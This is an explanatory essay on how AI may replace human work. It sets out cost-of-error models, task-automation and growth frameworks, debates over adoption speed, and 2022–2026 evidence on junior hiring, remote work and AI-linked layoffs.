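Forecasts of general automation have often been too early, so we can't assume the experts are also too cautious about whole occupations. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2016, Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, AI had proved useful in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but radiologists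 still made the decisions.

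## From ability to economy-wide replacement

An employer deciding whether to replace a person with AI has to count the cost of mistakes as well as wages. AI is the cheaper choice when

C + aL < W + hL

W is what a person costs per task, and C is what AI costs per task, including the time someone spends checking its work. L is the average loss from a mistake that nobody catches. h is the fraction of tasks on which the person makes such a mistake, and a is the same fraction for the AI.

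Suppose an insurer pays $100 to have a person settle a claim, and 2% of these settlements contain a mistake that costs $2,000. Including mistakes, the person costs an average of $140 per claim. AI would cost $10 per claim, plus $20 for a check. It would save money as long as fewer than 5.5% of its settlements still contained a $2,000 mistake after the check.

| Loss per mistake | Person's cost, including mistakes | Highest error rate at which AI is cheaper |
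|---|---|---|
| $200 | $104 | 37% |
| $2,000 | $140 | 5.5% |
| $20,000 | $500 | 2.35% |
| $200,000 | $4,100 | 2.04% |

AI can make far more mistakes than a person and still save money if each mistake costs little. But it has to be almost as accurate as the person when mistakes are expensive, however little the AI itself costs. If each mistake loses $20,000, even free AI that needed no checking would have to keep its error rate below 2.5%.

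Checking the AI's work can use up much of the saving. On OpenAI's GDPval test, reviewing it took more than a quarter as long as doing the task. People threatened with replacement may also accept lower pay. If they take $70 per claim instead of $100, the highest error rate at which AI still saves money falls from 5.5% to 4% for errors that lose $2,000 each, and some employers will keep them on.

Employers can also replace people without dismissing anyone. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a small labour market in which AI applies for the same jobs as people. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, it raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points. Firms created new positions, and 94% of dismissed workers found another job at some point, but about 12 fewer people had work at the end. When the simulation ruled out dismissals, there were still five fewer people in work, because AI filled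 some of the openings.

### What automating tasks does to jobs

Economists usually model automation as machines taking over tasks, not whole jobs. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's framework, automation has opposing effects on the demand for labour. People lose the tasks that machines take over, but production becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more and employers may need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks that only people can do may also appear.

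Suppose a small conference takes ten hours to organise, and AI does nine of those hours of work. One organiser can now run ten conferences in the time it used to take to run one. If lower prices lead clients to hold ten times as many conferences, as many organisers are needed as before. If clients hold only twice as many, four out of five organisers are no longer needed.

Acemoglu applied the framework to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). For small changes, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years. That gives 4.6% of tasks, and with savings of about 14% on each, productivity rises by at most 0.66% over the decade. The corresponding increase in GDP is 1.1% to 1.6%,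 according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

The result depends heavily on these inputs. If half of the exposed tasks became profitable to automate and the savings doubled, the gain would be nearly 3%. Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices, estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. Acemoglu's figures for cost savings came from early experiments with chatbots, so they don't cover agents that can do a week's work. His formula is also an approximation for small changes, so it doesn't apply to an economy in which AI replaces most workers.

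Counting the tasks AI can do may also give the wrong idea of its effect on an occupation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of a job's steps matters when they depend on one another. Suppose AI can do four of a job's eight steps. If the four come in a row, a person may need to check only the final result. If they alternate with human steps, the person may have to check the AI's work four times. At $20 per check, that would cost $80 instead of $20.

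### Why the last tasks matter most

In economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of production, one failed step ruins the product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's conclusion that automating some steps makes the steps humans still do more valuable.

For example, a $1,000 product might take ten steps, one of which a person does. If each of the other nine steps succeeds 90% of the time, all nine succeed only 39% of the time. Raising the person's success rate from 90% to 99% then adds about $35 to the product's expected value. If machines do the other nine steps perfectly, the same improvement adds $90.

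In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti apply a related idea to the whole economy. Their model includes an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

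(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table uses this formula to calculate the increase in GDP from automating two kinds of work perfectly.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | All cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. At that value, the gain in output is limited unless the whole economy is automated. Perfect automation of 95% of the economy would multiply output by 3.6, and 99% would multiply it by 7.2.

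In this model, if some tasks always need people, the people who do them eventually earn almost all of the economy's income, because machine-made goods become so cheap and plentiful that most spending goes on human work. If machines take over every task, the owners of capital receive all the income. Whether AI can do the last few percent of tasks therefore matters more for wages than how well it does the first 90%.

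Jones and Tonetti also simulate how quickly automation might spread. If machines keep improving as they have in US private business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income isn't physically possible, so the second result mainly shows that nothing in the model limits growth once machines can do everything. They call their numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had already taken over.

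A critical blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its author expects automation to come earlier. Growth could also be rapid for a time despite bottlenecks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that a one-off increase in output can produce very high growth rates if it happens quickly. A 3.6-fold increase in output would mean growth of about 14% a year if it took ten years, but only about 3% a year if it took 40.

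### Models in which AI can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and let AI take over increasingly complex ones. Automation lowers wages by leaving people with fewer tasks, while investment in machines and computing power raises wages by making people more productive at the tasks they still do.

If there is no limit to how complex human work can be and automation is slow enough, people always have work, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse, because machines can then compete with people for every task. If a machine can do an hour's work for $5, no employer has a reason to pay a person more. Korinek and Suh find that wages may fall even before AI reaches the limit if automation outpaces investment. A fixed supply of resources such as land can deepen the fall.

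Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links economic growth to the computing power behind AI. Investment pays for more computing power and better software, which let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for further investment. This feedback can accelerate growth, but in the model, the cost of expanding quickly and the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the acceleration.

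*GATE* uses a single fixed number for how well AI and human work can replace each other. It leaves out rules that might reserve some work, such as a judge's, for people. According to its documentation, it also simplifies how hard-to-automate goods could hold back the rest of the economy.

Both models start from the assumption that more computing power or technical progress will eventually let AI do the remaining tasks. They show how that would affect wages and growth, but they are not evidence that AI will be able to do those tasks.

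### How quickly employers adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly. Companies first have to turn new methods into useful products, and then organisations have to change how they work. For example, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rearranged the building around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and people's jobs to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI.

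A profitable technology can spread slowly because smaller firms take longer to recover the cost of adopting it. In the insurer example, if AI makes mistakes on 3% of claims and each mistake costs $2,000, it saves $50 per claim. If reorganising the office costs $500,000, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year recovers that in about five weeks, while one with 1,000 needs ten years.

In a reply titled "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project argue that people have adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies. They also expect advanced AI to fit into a company as a new employee does, by reading the manuals and asking colleagues, so the company wouldn't have to reorganise first. New companies built around AI could also undercut those that are slow to change.

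Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that counting users exaggerates adoption, because many people use AI for only a small part of their work. Their case is strong for current systems, which still need careful instructions and checking, but weaker for AI that can learn a job like a new employee. The dispute about how fast AI will spread is therefore partly about what it will be able to do.

US businesses have adopted AI steadily but not explosively. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so later figures aren't comparable with that one. On the new question, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months. By December 2026, Goldman Sachs put the share at 25%, according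 to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). A business can count as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

Adoption has grown faster than reported effects on profit. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey can't show whether the benefits are small or delayed, since companies usually pay for new software and training before they save any money.

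### Physical work needs machines as well as software

An AI system that outperformed every accountant still couldn't rewire a house without a robot. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) separates AI for cognitive tasks from AI combined with advanced robots for physical tasks.

The hourly cost of a robot depends on how much it works. Suppose one costs $50,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of maintenance a year. It costs $5 an hour if it works 4,000 hours a year in a warehouse, but $40 an hour if a small restaurant uses it for 500.

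Building enough robots would also take time. If factories made a million robots in the first year and increased output by 50% a year, they would need about eight years to make 50 million, or about 13 years at 20% growth. AI might speed this up, and one robot could replace several people by working day and night. But a forecast of cognitive automation doesn't establish when physical automation will happen. Waymo's robotaxis show that AI can take over physical work, though the company has had to expand city by city.

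AI can increase demand for physical work. Goldman Sachs estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 US jobs beyond the industry's general trend since 2022. Office workers who lose their jobs may also compete for physical work, which would lower wages for that work and make robots less attractive to employers.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The clearest sign of substitution so far comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how many of each one's tasks language models could help with or take over.

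Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6%.

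The gap came mainly from less hiring. Young people in exposed occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than other young workers. Employment fell most where people use Claude to do tasks for them, not where they mainly use it to help with their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless warn that they haven't shown AI to be the cause. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and part of the later decline just reversed that boom. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to nine. This could mean that something else hurt graduates' jobs, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

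The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, it was 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

### Whether remote work is the cause

The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly jobs people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring because it makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. The paper analyses 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, UK, Canada and Australia.

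Lambert and Schindler found that high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, considered separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also fits their explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

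Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. They also found a decline in occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Forked Lightning suggests that AI and remote work may reinforce each other, because remote work turns office tasks into digital ones that AI can take over. The evidence isn't yet enough to separate their effects cleanly.

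Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. They used a national household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. The result didn't change when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is consistent with the payroll study, since graduates who can't find work in exposed occupations may take jobs in other occupations. But it is evidence against the idea that AI had already shut large numbers of graduates out of work.

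Workers without degrees are also affected. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that the numbers of workers under 30 and of workers without degrees fell in exposed occupations, while the number of graduates rose. Many exposed jobs are in office administration, which often doesn't require a degree.

### Hiring and layoffs in late 2026

Newer research also suggests that AI affects employment through hiring. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reports that US unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs faster.

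In France, occupations with ten percentage points more exposure to AI had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies than others in the same sector, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8% and 10.2%. The French shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for entry-level ones. This need not conflict with the Stanford payroll study, because a lack of vacancies harms job seekers more than experienced people who already have a job.

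Companies that use AI heavily may still be adding staff. A study of more than 21,000 US firms, reported in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), found that the firms that spent the most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adoption. But AI may not have caused the hiring, because fast-growing firms may both buy more AI and hire more people. They may also take business from competitors that then cut jobs. In an OECD survey, employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut it, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026).

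Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced US layoffs that it linked to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people a month in total. Monthly counts also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, IBTimes UK reports. These figures depend on the reasons companies give, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. They also exclude jobs that companies left unfilled because of AI.

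The national unemployment rate was 4% in November. In October, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What employment data can show about future AI

Comparisons between occupations can detect substitution while it is still too small to affect total employment. National data are strong evidence against the claim that AI had already caused mass unemployment by late 2026, but they can't refute a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet.

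A stable job market can be misleading. Suppose AI does nine of the ten hours of work needed to organise a conference, and clients hold ten times as many conferences. Employment among organisers would be unchanged, and an economist would find no sign of replacement. If AI then learned to do the tenth hour as well and as cheaply as the rest, clients would no longer need any organisers, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier employment data.

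The 19% gap doesn't confirm the forecast either, because employers may be using AI for beginners' tasks while still needing experienced people for everything else. Evidence of broader replacement would include experienced workers losing their jobs faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others, and firms maintaining their output for years without hiring replacements.
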